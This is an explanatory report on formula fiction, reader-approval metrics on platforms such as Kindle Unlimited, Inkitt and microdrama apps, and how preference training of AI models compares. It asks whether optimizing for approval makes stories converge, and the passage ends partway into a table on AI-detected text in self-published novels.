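# Formula fiction and preference-trained AI: does optimizing for audience approval make output converge?

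## What are formula fiction, engagement optimization and preference optimization?

Formula fiction reuses a combination of plot, characters and setting that is familiar enough for readers to predict how the story will go. Detective stories, westerns and romance novels are the usual examples. Engagement optimization means choosing or changing works to raise some measure of their use, such as reading time, completion or payment per episode. Publishers and story apps do this with fiction. Preference optimization is a stage in training the kind of AI models behind chatbots. Judges compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones the judges preferred.

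Formula fiction, engagement optimization and preference optimization all depend on an audience's approval. If the maker of a story, or of a model that writes stories, keeps adjusting it toward whatever people liked last time, the results may all end up alike. That idea combines several claims, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

### The romance novel as a formula

This report uses "formulaic" as a description, not as the insult reviewers intend, because the romance trade makes a formula part of its own definition of the genre. Romance Writers of America's *About the Romance Genre* defines a romance by "a central love story and an emotionally satisfying and optimistic ending". Readers call that ending the HEA, for "happily ever after". EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Romance novel* reports that readers on social media seem keener on a conventional HEA than the official wording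 implies. In Culturess' *See the Love Lowdown study from Harlequin + An Editor Interview* (2023), Harlequin editor Stacy Boyd also said that a happy ending defines the genre, although the publisher's research found that people also count friends, family and career as part of it.

In *Romance Once and Future Queen*, the literary scholar John Cawelti (1978) outlined the romance plot. A sudden change, such as a new job or a death in the family, brings the heroine into an "enchanted" world, which is dangerous but also a place where people fall permanently in love. There she meets an older, often richer hero who strikes her as arrogant. The reader can tell at once that they belong together. Suspicion, secrets or unfaithfulness keep them apart through the middle of the book, until the obstacles disappear and they plan to marry. An accompanying tongue-in-cheek chart offers five ways to begin (the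 heroine becomes a governess, or takes a jet to Europe) and five heroes to meet (a menacing stranger, a Wall Street broker). These combine into twenty-five openings, and every path on the chart ends in the same line.

The opening chapter of Cawelti's *Adventure, Mystery, and Romance* (1976) explains why people enjoy stories whose endings they already know. People want order and safety, which become dull, but they also want excitement and risk, which become frightening. These needs conflict in ordinary life, and a formula story satisfies both. The reader feels suspense when the heroine is in danger, but the suspense stays pleasant because heroines in such books always end up safe. Cawelti's example of a master is Alfred Hitchcock, whose film *Frenzy* makes viewers half suspect that this time the innocent man won't be saved, an effect that depends on their knowing that he usually is.

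Books that share a formula can still differ in much of what their readers notice, which complicates any attempt to measure sameness. Cawelti compares a formula to the tune under a jazz solo, because listeners are bored if the player merely repeats the tune but lose the pleasure of hearing it varied if the player drops it altogether. Sherlock Holmes is a stock figure, the scientific reasoner, but Conan Doyle also made him a dreamer who takes drugs and plays the violin for hours. Occasionally a variation catches on and becomes a formula itself, as Dashiell Hammett's new type of detective did.

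Formula also lets writers work faster, because they already know the pattern, and it reduces publishers' risk. Cawelti had heard that any paperback western sold enough to cover its costs, while many serious novels lost money.

### Formula before digital platforms

Publishers worked this way long before anyone could count pages read. In 1860 Erastus Beadle of New York launched his "Dime Novels", mostly westerns and adventure tales for boys, and by 1865 he had sold nearly five million copies. In a passage printed beside Cawelti's article, the historian Henry Nash Smith credits Beadle's editor, Orville Victor, with perfecting formulas that any number of writers could use and changing them with the market. Victor relied on what Smith called an "almost seismographic intuition" for popular taste. One of Victor's writers, Prentiss Ingraham, wrote more than 600 novels. Smith thought the results subliterary,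 a harsher judgment than Cawelti's.

Early in the twentieth century, Edward Stratemeyer's company, the Stratemeyer Syndicate, produced children's series by drawing up plot outlines, hiring writers to fill them in and publishing the books under invented names. Several people wrote the Hardy Boys books as "Franklin W. Dixon". After the Second World War, the British romance publisher Mills & Boon sold serial rights to women's weeklies, whose editors often demanded substantial changes based on what they thought readers would like. According to Jezebel's *How Harlequin Became the Most Famous Name in Romance*, the novels became more commercial as a result.

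Harlequin bought Mills & Boon in the early 1970s. Harlequin's new president, W. Lawrence Heisey, had spent thirteen years at the household-goods company Procter & Gamble. According to Library and Archives Canada, he launched a research programme to find out what settings, characters and plots typical readers wanted, and put the books into supermarkets and drug stores. *Marketing Love* (2021), a business history of the two firms, lists product standardization among their methods. Time's *What Women Want or Kitsch Rewarded*, a report from Heisey's early years at Harlequin, summarized the formula as an exotic setting, a demure heroine whose social position is as modest as the reader's, and a rich, arrogant hero who patronizes her before he sweeps her away. Heisey was then offering two million copies of a single title at 15 cents each, on the premise that the books were addictive.

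The research did not stop the formula from changing. According to an account of the firm on a Duke University site, bolder, more explicit writers were outselling Harlequin's chaste novels, and sensual heroines soon replaced the wholesome ones. Attention to sales led Harlequin to keep the happy ending but change much of the story before it.

So similar plots do not prove that anyone optimized them. Formula can arise without reader surveys because writers and readers need shared conventions, busy writers need a pattern, or cautious publishers copy last year's successes. The romance pattern is far older than Harlequin, and *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) is one of its models. Showing that audience measurement causes formula requires comparing the same kind of fiction before and after measurement began, or comparing fiction with and without it.

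Beadle and Heisey could not count the pages people read, as platforms can, but they did adjust their books to what people bought. Schock (2021), in *The Formation and Social Function of Popular Film Genres*, describes film formulas as the slow outcome of many audiences "voting yea or nay" on topics, characters and endings. Digital measurement made this existing feedback faster and much more detailed. Aiming at approval doesn't guarantee it, however. Cawelti (1971), in *Notes toward an Aesthetic of Popular Culture*, pointed out that if it did, most Hollywood films and pulp novels would be as popular as Hitchcock at his best.

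### Approval signals

An approval signal is any measured sign that an audience likes something. Beadle had sales figures and little else to judge by. A reading app can collect several signals, ranging roughly from those that show the least commitment from a reader to those that show the most.

| Signal | What the person did | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Opened the story | Whether the text lived up to its title or cover |
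| Page read | Stayed for a page | Whether the reader enjoyed it, skimmed it or was only hunting for the outcome |
| Completion | Reached the end | Whether the end was worth reaching; a short story also has an advantage over a long one |
| Payment | Spent money | Disappointment afterwards, and the tastes of people who cannot pay |
| Rating | Gave a verdict | The many readers who never rate, and the reasons of those who do |
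| Choice between two texts | Compared them and picked one | How much better the winner was, whether both were bad, and every text not on offer |

The order of the rows is debatable. A reader gives up more by paying than by rating, and choosing between two texts may require only the judge's attention. That choice comes last because the person has to compare the texts directly, which a buyer in a shop may never do. Later sections cover platforms that pay writers by the page or charge readers by the episode, which rely on the kinds of feedback in the middle rows.

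None of these signals records why people made their choices. When Janice Radway interviewed a bookseller's customers for *Reading the Romance*, she asked what they liked about the novels. She expected to hear about plots, but they talked about the act of reading, which took them away from housework and other people's demands. The stories mattered as well (they "usually turn out the way you wish life really was", one reader wrote), but a publisher who sees only the sale cannot tell how much of it came from the plot and how much from the chance to get away.

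### Preference optimization

AI developers rely heavily on the signal in the last row. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization comes next, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

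Suppose someone asks for a short story about a widower who takes in a lodger. The model writes two versions, and a judge reads both and marks one as better. Developers gather a great many such choices, on all sorts of requests, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

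P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

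If six judges in ten prefer the first widower story, it ends up about 0.4 points ahead. The gap is the same whether six judges love it and four can't stand it, or every judge is nearly indifferent and would choose it only slightly more often than the other.

Now the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a cost for moving away from the model they started with, the reference model. This is the KL penalty, named after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. Training then tries to make the following as large as possible:

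average score − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The KL term is calculated from the answers the new model might write. Each answer's probability under the new model is divided by its probability under the reference model, and the natural logarithm of the result is taken. These logarithms are then averaged, weighting each answer by how often the new model writes it. For example, an answer whose probability has risen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 has a logarithm of about 2.3. Developers choose β, and a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point, which limits how much it can change to raise its score.

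Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry formula, but no separate reward model. It scores an answer as β times the logarithm just described, and training raises that score for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. SFT needs no rejected answers, and the only taste it reflects is that of whoever wrote or picked the examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program judges the answers, for instance by running the model's code to see whether it passes its tests. This suits mathematics and programming but is of little use for deciding which widower story is better. For that, developers still need someone's preference, or another model's imitation of it.

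### The argument under test

Convergence means growing similarity among works, and the word covers three different findings. Convergence at one time means that works in one group are more alike than works in another group from the same period, as when stories written with an AI model resemble each other more than stories written without one. Convergence over time means that this decade's novels are more alike than those of an earlier decade. Convergence within one genre means that romances, for example, grow more alike, which could happen even as new genres made fiction as a whole more varied. Whether works look similar also depends on which feature is measured. Romance Writers of America lists seven subgenres, from historical to paranormal, all with the same kind of ending, so romances vary widely in setting but hardly at all in how they end.

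Harlequin under Heisey fits the first two steps of the argument below. The third step fits less easily because formula fiction is so old. The fourth compares a market of many competing writers to the training of a single model that then writes for millions of people.

1. Publishers and platforms measure their audience's approval.
2. They optimize for it, by selecting, paying for and rewriting works so as to raise the measure.
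3. As a result the works converge, over time or within their genres.
4. Preference training has the same structure: developers measure judges' approval and change the model so as to raise it.
5. So AI models converge too, and their answers become more alike than those of the base models they came from.

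## How do reading platforms turn reader behaviour into stories?

Harlequin had to commission research to learn what its readers wanted. A reading app collects this kind of information continuously, because people read inside it. A writer posts a story, or just the first few chapters, and the app logs who opens it, how far they get and whether they pay to continue. The company uses the logs to rank stories or to test different versions of the same one. It promotes the stories that do well and may have them rewritten. Other writers see what is popular and write something similar, and the app logs what readers do with those stories too.

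Companies take on different parts of this work. Amazon doesn't change the text, but pays authors by the page and lets them work out what to write. Inkitt, a self-publishing start-up, experiments on the stories themselves. ReelShort and other apps that sell serials by the episode choose where in the plot to ask for money.

### Kindle Unlimited and payment by the page

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription, lets members read as much as they like for $11.99 a month in the US (Caron, 2026, *Kindle+ for Authors*). Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ in October 2026 and added audiobooks (Ricci, 2026, *Kindle Unlimited Is Now Kindle+*). Many of its books are self-published through Kindle Direct Publishing. Authors enrol an e-book for 90 days at a time, during which no other shop may sell it, though public libraries may lend it (Breed, *Kindle Unlimited or wide?*).

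When the service began in July 2014, Amazon paid a flat fee for each borrow once the reader had got past the first tenth of the book, whatever its length. *KDP Fund Nudges Up Again* (Cader, 2014) reported that Amazon divided $6.5 million among roughly 4.68 million borrows for November 2014, or $1.39 each. The flat fee favoured short books, because an author who cut a 300-page romance into five instalments could collect five fees from the same reader.

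On 1 July 2015 Amazon began paying for pages read instead. In the announcement that BroadwayWorld reprinted, the company said authors had asked for payments that reflected how long books were and how much of them people read. The rule, which Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+* still sets out in much the same form, comes down to one fraction:

author's payment = monthly fund × (pages read of the author's books ÷ all pages read)

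Only the first reading of a page counts, so a novel that someone rereads every winter earns no more than one they read once. Amazon counts "normalized" pages, calculated with standard type and spacing, so that authors can't raise the count with large print. Caron estimates that an 80,000-word novel has about 380 of these pages, or roughly 210 words per page.

The switch moved money from short books to long ones, and from books that people start to books that people finish. Written Word Media's *kdp global fund payouts*, a running list that many authors consult, puts the first month's US rate at $0.005779 a page. Set against the November 2014 fee, that gives:

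| What one subscriber read | Payment per borrow, November 2014 | Payment per page, July 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| All of a 30-page story | $1.39 | $0.17 |
| 60 pages of a 380-page novel | $1.39 | $0.35 |
| All of a 380-page novel | $1.39 | $2.20 |
| All of a 600-page novel | $1.39 | $3.47 |

The two rules paid the same for about 240 pages.

Suppose 1,000 American subscribers opened the 380-page novel in August 2026. Four hundred finished it and the other 600 gave up after 60 pages, for a total of 400 × 380 + 600 × 60 = 188,000 pages read. Breed gives that month's US rate as $0.005170 per page, so the author earned about $972. If the 600 had each read another 60 pages, the author would have earned $186 more.

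The author can't control the rate, which depends on how many pages other authors' readers read and how Amazon divides the fund between countries. In July 2026 the rate was $0.004221 per page, so the same 188,000 pages would have earned only about $794, even though July's fund was larger, at $67.6 million compared with $66 million. Amazon announces the size of the fund, and Written Word Media calculates the US rate by dividing authors' royalties by the pages in their sales reports.

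Over the longer run, the fund has grown while the rate per page has fallen. Written Word Media's list shows the fund rising from $2.5 million in July 2014 to $58.1 million in June 2025. By October 2026 it had reached $67.7 million, according to the Amazon notices collected in Releasebot's *Kindle Direct Publishing Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The US rate fell from 0.58 cents a page in July 2015 to 0.43 cents in June 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Members now read far more pages. Amazon counted 1.9 billion normalized pages for June 2015, a figure that *1.9 billion KU pages read in June* used to predict the first page rate almost exactly. Dividing August 2026's fund by that month's US rate suggests roughly 13 billion pages, though the estimate is imprecise because other countries have their own rates.

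Amazon also pays a monthly bonus, which came to $3.4 million in October 2026. Amazon says it depends on "a variety of customer signals in addition to pages read". The company doesn't list those signals, so they are harder to write for than a published page rate.

### Series, padding and the limits of the evidence

Authors don't control the rate, so they can earn more only by getting more pages read. Breed advises that the programme suits genres whose fans read several books a week, authors who publish often, and above all authors with a series, since a subscriber who finishes the first volume can open the second at no extra cost. This is one adviser's view of what pays, and Breed gives no figures on what authors wrote. But a series reuses its characters and setting, two of the three ingredients of a formula.

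Some authors found easier ways to raise the count. They filled the back of a new novel with their older ones, sometimes the same ones in book after book, which other authors called stuffing. In the early days, the system also assumed that readers had read everything before the furthest point they reached, so a link near the front that jumped to the back could turn one tap into hundreds of paid pages. All authors drew on the same fund, so padding cost both Amazon and honest authors money.

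Amazon changed how it counts pages in early 2016. *Amazon's Tale of Two Borrows Continues* (Cader, 2016) reported the new method and January's rate, which had dropped 10.6% in a month to 0.412 cents a page even though the fund had reached a record $15 million. Cader doesn't attribute the drop to padding, and heavier reading after Christmas would also have lowered the rate. Amazon now pays for at most 3,000 pages of a title per customer, according to Breed. At the August 2026 rate, that is $15.51, more than the customer's monthly subscription. Amazon also forbids authors from giving subscribers money, gifts or prize draw entries for reading their books.

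Since September 2026, authors have also been limited to creating two new e-books a week. FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026) describes a count, which Amazon disputes, showing that the number of new e-books each month has tripled since 2022. The weekly limit would still have allowed Prentiss Ingraham to publish all 600 of his dime novels in under six years.

Stuffing shows that the payment rule changed how some people put books together, but not that it changed their plots. The novel at the front of a stuffed book may be the one its author would have written anyway.

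Payment records don't include the texts, so they can't show whether the stories changed, but the switch of July 2015 offers a good way to find out. Amazon changed the rule for the whole programme on a single day and left ordinary e-book sales as they were. A researcher with the texts could compare enrolled books with books sold only in the ordinary way, before and after that day, on their length, chapter endings and similarity of plot. A change in the enrolled books alone would point to the payment rule, while a change in both groups would point to fashion or some other common cause. However, writers of short fiction had good reason to leave when the fee per borrow ended, and their departure would have raised the average length of enrolled books even if the remaining authors wrote exactly as before. Following the same authors across the switch would avoid this problem.

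### Inkitt and tests on the text

Amazon's authors have to guess why people stopped reading, while Inkitt can test a guess on its readers. Writers post stories on its website, where anyone can read them free, and the company moves promising ones to Galatea, its paid app. Inkitt can therefore see which stories hold people's attention before it spends anything on them.

Much of what outsiders know about the next stage at Inkitt comes from Vauhini Vara's April 2025 feature in Bloomberg Businessweek. Drawing on that feature, Hershberger (2025) notes in *Inside Inkitt* that the company uses AI to create stories and video from a writer's ideas, a change of direction Inkitt had mentioned when it raised money from investors. AI Sidequest's *This Startup Wants to Automate Fiction* compares the company's methods to the A/B tests that websites run on headlines.

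In an A/B test, a company divides its readers at random into two groups and shows each group a different version. Suppose 5,000 people get an episode in which the heroine learns the hero's secret, and another 5,000 get one in which she nearly does. In the first group 30% go on to the next episode, and in the second 32% do. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the company has a fairly good reason to keep the second version. That reason would be weaker if this were the best result out of fifty tests.

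The random split makes this much stronger evidence than a chart of popular books, since the two groups of readers should otherwise be alike. It also differs from the comparisons in preference training, where one judge reads both answers. Each reader on an app sees only one version and doesn't have to judge which is better. The company learns which version more people kept reading.

Tests like this make stories more alike only if the same changes keep winning. If delaying the secret works in every romance, and Inkitt tests every romance, they will all end up with late secrets. But if the delay works in a story about a jealous duke and ruins one about a cheerful vet, testing will leave the two as different as they were, or make them more different. Deciding between these possibilities would require a record of which changes won in which stories, which Inkitt has.

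Testing is also limited because each test compares a story with a slightly altered version of itself. Many tests can thoroughly improve an episode without anyone trying a quite different story that might have done even better.

Longreads, recommending Vara's feature, speculated that a company able to track readers' reactions as they happen and rewrite quickly with AI might come to see literature as "infinitely adaptable to a consumer's desires". To measure how far Inkitt has gone in that direction, researchers would need copies of the same stories from before and after the company changed them.

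### Selling stories by the episode

Microdramas are serials filmed vertically for phones, in episodes of a minute or two. The first episodes are free and viewers pay for the rest, so the writer has to end the last free episode on a strong cliffhanger. It might end, for example, as a bride lifts her veil and the groom sees that he has married the wrong sister. Pocket FM, an audio app that began in India, sells its serials in a similar way.

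Unlike someone who buys a novel, a reader of this kind of serial decides again at every episode whether to continue, so small differences in how many people continue add up quickly. Suppose 1,000 people buy the first of sixty paid episodes, and 95% of the buyers of each episode also buy the next. About 50 of them will buy the last one, and the app will sell about 19,100 episodes in total. If 97% continue each time, about 165 people will buy the last episode and total sales will rise to about 28,000, an increase of almost half. This gives writers a reason to end every episode on a cliffhanger, not only the one before the first payment.

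Crazy Maple Studio, a Californian company with Chinese backing, owns ReelShort, one of the best-known microdrama apps. According to *ReelShort and Crazy Maple Studio* (2025), a case study from the business school INSEAD, the app started modestly in 2022 and within two years had 78.6 million downloads, 50 million monthly users and $272.9 million in revenue. That is about $3.47 per download. Most free apps of this kind earn most of their money from a minority of users who pay a lot, so spending is probably very uneven, and the stories that earn most may be the ones that suit that minority.

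INSEAD credits the company with bringing a Chinese storytelling formula, rooted in web novels, to a worldwide audience. A studio that adapts a popular web novel begins with a plot that readers have already paid for, chapter by chapter. If the series sells in one country, the studio can reshoot the script elsewhere with local actors. This costs little because the episodes are short and use few sets.

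Whether this counts as convergence depends on which works one compares. Chinese and American serials have grown more alike because some of them now share a formula. But American viewers have gained a kind of story that their own studios weren't making in that form, so the range of what they can watch has probably widened. The revenue figures show that many people will pay to learn what happens next, but they don't measure how similar the scripts are.

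### What Chinese web novelists learn from experience

China's web-novel sites, where that formula came from, have sold fiction by the chapter since the 2000s. *Learning in Creative Tasks* (Zhong, 2024) uses confidential records from one of the largest sites to study 57,206 books written between 2005 and 2022 by 6,561 authors, each of whom had more than 1,000 followers by the end of that period. Readers get the first 20 to 30 chapters free and then pay 0.03 yuan per 1,000 characters, or about 45 US cents per 100,000. The site keeps half. It also fixes the price, which is useful for research because authors can't attract readers with discounts.

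Some of these authors test an idea on readers before writing the book. They post a "preview title", which has a premise and little or no story, and see how many people follow it. Some do it to get a date stamp on an idea before a rival uses it. Zhong found 92,681 titles by authors with more than 1,000 followers in the site's public listings for January 2021, and the breakdown implies that about 18,700 of them, or one in five, were previews. So testing ideas on readers is common practice there, and authors do it of their own accord. However, some new books lost the followers they had gained as previews once the plot was under way.

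To test whether authors get better with experience, Zhong needed a measure that wouldn't rise simply because an author had become famous. Zhong calculated retention by dividing the number of clicks on a book's tenth paid chapter by the number on its free first chapter. The average is 0.13, so for every 100 people who open a book, about 13 get ten chapters past the paywall. Fame makes little difference to retention. Authors with more than 5,000 followers attract about three times as many clicks on their first chapters as less popular authors, but their average retention is only 0.14.

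Zhong then compared each author's later books with their earlier ones, allowing for genre, length and month of publication. After five million characters of practice, retention was 7.6% higher. On a base of 13 readers in every 100, that is only about one extra reader. Five million characters is nearly six times the length of *The Count of Monte Cristo* in Chinese, and writing that much takes even the most prolific authors three to five years.

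Authors varied widely around this average. Zhong sorted them into four groups by how well their first books had kept readers. Over the course of five million characters, the weakest quarter improved by 16.1%, the next by 7.4% and the third by 3.6%, while the strongest quarter did not improve. These authors therefore grew more alike in their ability to keep readers. We can't tell from Zhong's records whether their books also grew more alike, because the records cover clicks and sales but not what the stories were like.

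If the authors were mastering the formula of a particular genre, practice in that genre should have helped them more than practice in general. Zhong could separate the two because about half the authors had written in more than one broad genre. General experience accounted for most of the gain in the share of readers who stayed for ten paid chapters, and experience in the genre had no statistically detectable additional effect. But experience in the genre explained almost all of the improvement in the share who bought at least one paid chapter. Knowing the genre seems to help an author make the first sale, while keeping the reader afterwards seems to depend on skills that carry over between genres.

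Zhong also considered whether authors improved mainly by learning what their customers liked, and concluded that they did not. That counts somewhat against the idea that experienced authors succeed by giving readers a known formula. It doesn't rule the idea out, because some techniques work in any genre. An author who has learned to end each chapter on a cliffhanger can do it in a ghost story as easily as in a romance, and that skill would look like general experience in Zhong's figures.

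Books whose authors uploaded an extra 1,000 characters a day had 3.5% better retention, nearly half the gain from five million characters of practice. The median author uploads about 2,600 characters a day. Faster uploading may improve retention, but authors may also write faster because their books are doing well. Experienced authors wrote more slowly than new ones, and long breaks between books did not hurt them with readers.

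All these results concern authors who had already found an audience, which most don't. Only about a tenth of the authors who joined the site in each year from 2007 to 2019 had passed 1,000 followers by January 2021. A third of all authors on the site had worked on just one novel. Even among the more successful authors, those who had stopped writing tended to be the ones whose readers drifted away. When so many authors leave, the mix of stories on a site can change a good deal even if those who remain write exactly as before.

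## Has fiction become more uniform as measurement has spread?

If constant feedback from readers makes stories converge, recent fiction should be more uniform than fiction from earlier decades. Critics who believe it is more uniform usually point to bestseller lists and the box office, where the same names keep appearing. Researchers have compared the stories themselves much less often.

### Bestsellers and sequels

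Experimental History's *Pop Culture Has Become an Oligopoly* covers the ten bestselling books of every year from 1919 to 2017. In the 1950s a little over half of the authors had already had a top-ten book in the previous ten years, and by the end of the period about three-quarters had. Using Circana BookScan data on print sales from American retailers, Hershberger (2025) reported in *The New Bestsellers of 2024* that four authors wrote a fifth of that year's 200 bestselling print books in the US. Sarah J. Maas alone wrote sixteen.

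Even so, the biggest titles make up a small part of the trade. BookScan counted 762.4 million copies sold in the full year 2025, according to Publishers Weekly, and the top twenty titles made up 17 million of them, or 2.2%. Ten of the twenty were adult fiction. Those ten sold 7 million copies, about 4% of the roughly 184 million adult fiction copies that *Adult fiction stands out in 2025 US book trade roundup* (Books+Publishing, 2026) reports for the year to mid-December. These figures exclude e-books, the main market for self-published fiction.

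Series do dominate the top of the list. Of the fourteen novels and comics in the top twenty, eleven belong to a series, including the twentieth *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* and the thirteenth and fourteenth *Dog Man*. But the series don't resemble one another much. *Dog Man*, for example, has little in common with Rebecca Yarros's dragon-rider romance *Onyx Storm*.

The change is larger in film. Until 2000, according to Experimental History, about a quarter of each year's twenty top-grossing films were sequels, remakes or other offshoots of earlier films. Since 2010 the share has been more than half every year. *Examining The Franchise Economy*, by the film commentator cprfilm, classifies all 4,751 films that played in at least 500 American theatres from 2000 to early 2026. Franchise films rose only from one in five wide releases in 2000 to one in four in 2025, but their share of box-office revenue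 rose from 37% to 69%. Audience spending therefore shifted far more than the mix of films studios offered. The trend may be easing, since The Ankler reported in 2026 that original films were again outdoing all but the biggest franchises.

Sales can become concentrated while the works grow less alike. Suppose a hypothetical shop stocks ten novels and sells 1,000 copies a year. In the first year, all ten are governess romances with the same plot, and each sells 100 copies. In the second year, the novels come from ten different genres, and one sells 910 copies while the others sell ten each. The top title's share of sales has risen from 10% to 91%, yet the shop's stock is far more varied. But its customers are more likely to be reading the same book. The chance that two randomly chosen copies sold in the same year are the same title has risen from about 10% to 83%.

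Concentration may have causes other than audience measurement. The media scholar Andrew deWaard, in an interview with UC San Diego Today, blames mergers and financial incentives for the many derivative films and songs. Another explanation, from Experimental History, is that people with too many options fall back on names they know.

### Romance, fantasy and new subgenres

American print sales of adult fiction are nearly 50% higher than in 2020, Circana told Publishers Weekly. Fantasy grew fastest in 2024, by 35.8% according to Publishers Weekly (2025), but fell 8.7% in 2025, to 24.1 million copies. Romance rose 3.9% in 2025 to almost 44 million, just under a quarter of adult fiction. Part of fantasy's fall may come from how BookScan classifies romantasy, a blend of the two genres. BookScan has no category for it and counted *Onyx Storm* as romance.

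A growing genre can also become more varied. In mid-2025 Circana (2025) reported that several of the fastest-growing romance authors wrote dark romance, with antiheroes and paranormal themes, and that readers were moving away from "rosier" subjects. Dark romance is a departure from Heisey's demure heroines.

LitRPG is a clearer case of something new. These novels run on the rules of video games. Characters gain levels, and the text may report their scores. Matt Dinniman originally self-published *Dungeon Crawler Carl*, in which aliens force the survivors of a ruined Earth through a deadly game. In April 2026 it was third on the US trade paperback list carried by WTOP (2026). Self-publishing lets such a subgenre survive while it is small, because listing an e-book costs almost nothing. If 3,000 Kindle Unlimited subscribers had each read a 500-page LitRPG novel, its author would have earned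 about $7,750 at the August 2026 rate. That is too little for a New York publisher with an office and a print run to pay for, but it may be enough for someone who writes four books a year.

The literary scholar Mark McGurl argued in *Everything and Less* (2021) that Amazon produces both repetition and niches. A shop that treats a novel as a service to a customer has good reason to offer readers more books like the ones they enjoyed, and to divide their tastes into ever finer categories. McGurl's reading would explain why *Dungeon Crawler Carl* could find an audience and why so many other books about dungeons followed. If it is right, books should be converging within subgenres while fiction as a whole becomes more varied. But McGurl's argument rests on his interpretation of novels and of Amazon, and confirming the pattern would require measuring similarity within and between subgenres over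 time.

### Comparing the works themselves

The longest measurement of film plots shows no steady slide into sameness. Sreenivasan (2013), in *Quantitative analysis of the evolution of novelty in cinema through crowdsourced keywords*, used the plot keywords that visitors to the Internet Movie Database attach to films, such as "held-at-gunpoint" or "father-son-relationship". The data covered 21,583 American films from 1929 to 1998. Each keyword gets a score that depends on how rare it has been up to that point:

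keyword's novelty = log(1/P) ÷ log(N)

N is the number of films so far, including the new one, and P is the share of them that have the keyword. If N is 10,000, a keyword that 100 of the films have scores 0.5, and one that has never appeared before scores 1. A film's novelty is the average score of its keywords.

The median novelty score fell slightly between 1929 and 1945 and rose in the mid-1960s, as a new generation of directors changed Hollywood's themes and style. Otherwise the decades look much alike, and the most common score in each was between 0.53 and 0.63. Sreenivasan attributes the early dip to block booking, under which cinemas had to take a studio's films in bundles, so even a stale film was sure to be shown. If that is correct, plots became less novel when studios needed the audience's approval less, which is the opposite of what the argument under test predicts.

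The measure has weaknesses. Users wrote the keywords for many of the films decades after release, and they wrote more keywords for famous films. The measure also compares each film only with earlier ones. If every studio made its first disaster movie in the same year, all of those movies could score as novel even though they closely resembled one another.

The best evidence for novels comes from France. *Serialization and the Character-System* (2026) examines 12,011 French novels published between 1800 and 1940 and measures how unequally their characters share the central place in the story. Novels built around one hero score higher than those with a large ensemble. The average score fell to a minimum in the 1850s and 1860s and then rose again. But novels of the same period still varied widely, with a typical spread about two and a half times the size of that whole change in the average.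 About a third of the novels from the low point scored higher than the average novel at the peak.

*Latent Structures of Intertextuality in French Fiction* (2024) compares the wording of about 12,000 novels, leaving out pairs by the same author. On average, a novel is most similar to others from its own year. So similarity among this year's romances would be surprising only if they resembled each other more than romances from the same year did in the past.

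Other forms of popular culture have also shown growing similarity. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) finds that the lyrics of songs entered in an Italian festival have become more alike over the decades, both within each year's contest and between years. *Niche vs. Cliché* (2026) finds that recurring visual motifs in film posters were most common before the 1950s, least common in the 1970s and 1980s, and have become more common since. However, posters are advertisements, and two films with the same poster can have quite different plots.

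None of this evidence covers recent novels, which matter most here. *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change* (2024), a study of which books were ahead of their time, covers 8,918 works of English-language fiction but stops in 2000, seven years before the first Kindle. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) notes that none of the earlier computational work it reviews focused on books from the past two decades.

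### E-books since the arrival of language models

Two large studies from 2026 cover recent books, though they mainly measure how many people buy or read them. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, revised in May, that uses two samples from Amazon. One is a random sample of 331,360 e-books, weighted to represent the ten million released from 2020 to 2025. The other contains all 479,650 e-books released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, such as romantasy and US travel, which makes it possible to follow authors over their careers.

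They measure use by the number of customer ratings a book has received, adjusted for how long it has been on sale. They also treat this as a measure of quality, which they define as whatever makes people buy a book. To find AI text, they ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 titles through a commercial detector.

Monthly releases tripled by their count, which Amazon disputes. By late 2025, more than 60% of new titles contained text detected as AI-generated. These books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. Average use fell, but the number of moderately popular books rose, as would happen if 100 of 1,000 new books found a decent audience one year and 150 of 3,000 did the next. The success rate would halve, but readers would have fifty more books worth their time. The top 200 books in each category and month were no more popular than before.

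Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the AI books released in 2025 raised consumer surplus, the benefit readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7%. Their January version put the gain from AI at a quarter to a half, but it compared a catalogue built entirely at the old rate of release with one built entirely at the new rate. The revision compares a single year's books with and without the AI titles, which is a more direct test. Most of the popularity gap between AI books and others was due to differences in who used AI. New authors and those with weaker records used it more, and only 35 to 40% of the gap remained when comparing books the same author wrote with and without it. Authors active before 2023 released more books afterwards, so the newcomers did not drive them out.

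The other study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers the authors' side of the market. The researchers checked the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026 and matched them to daily sales.

| Share of text detected as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
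|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

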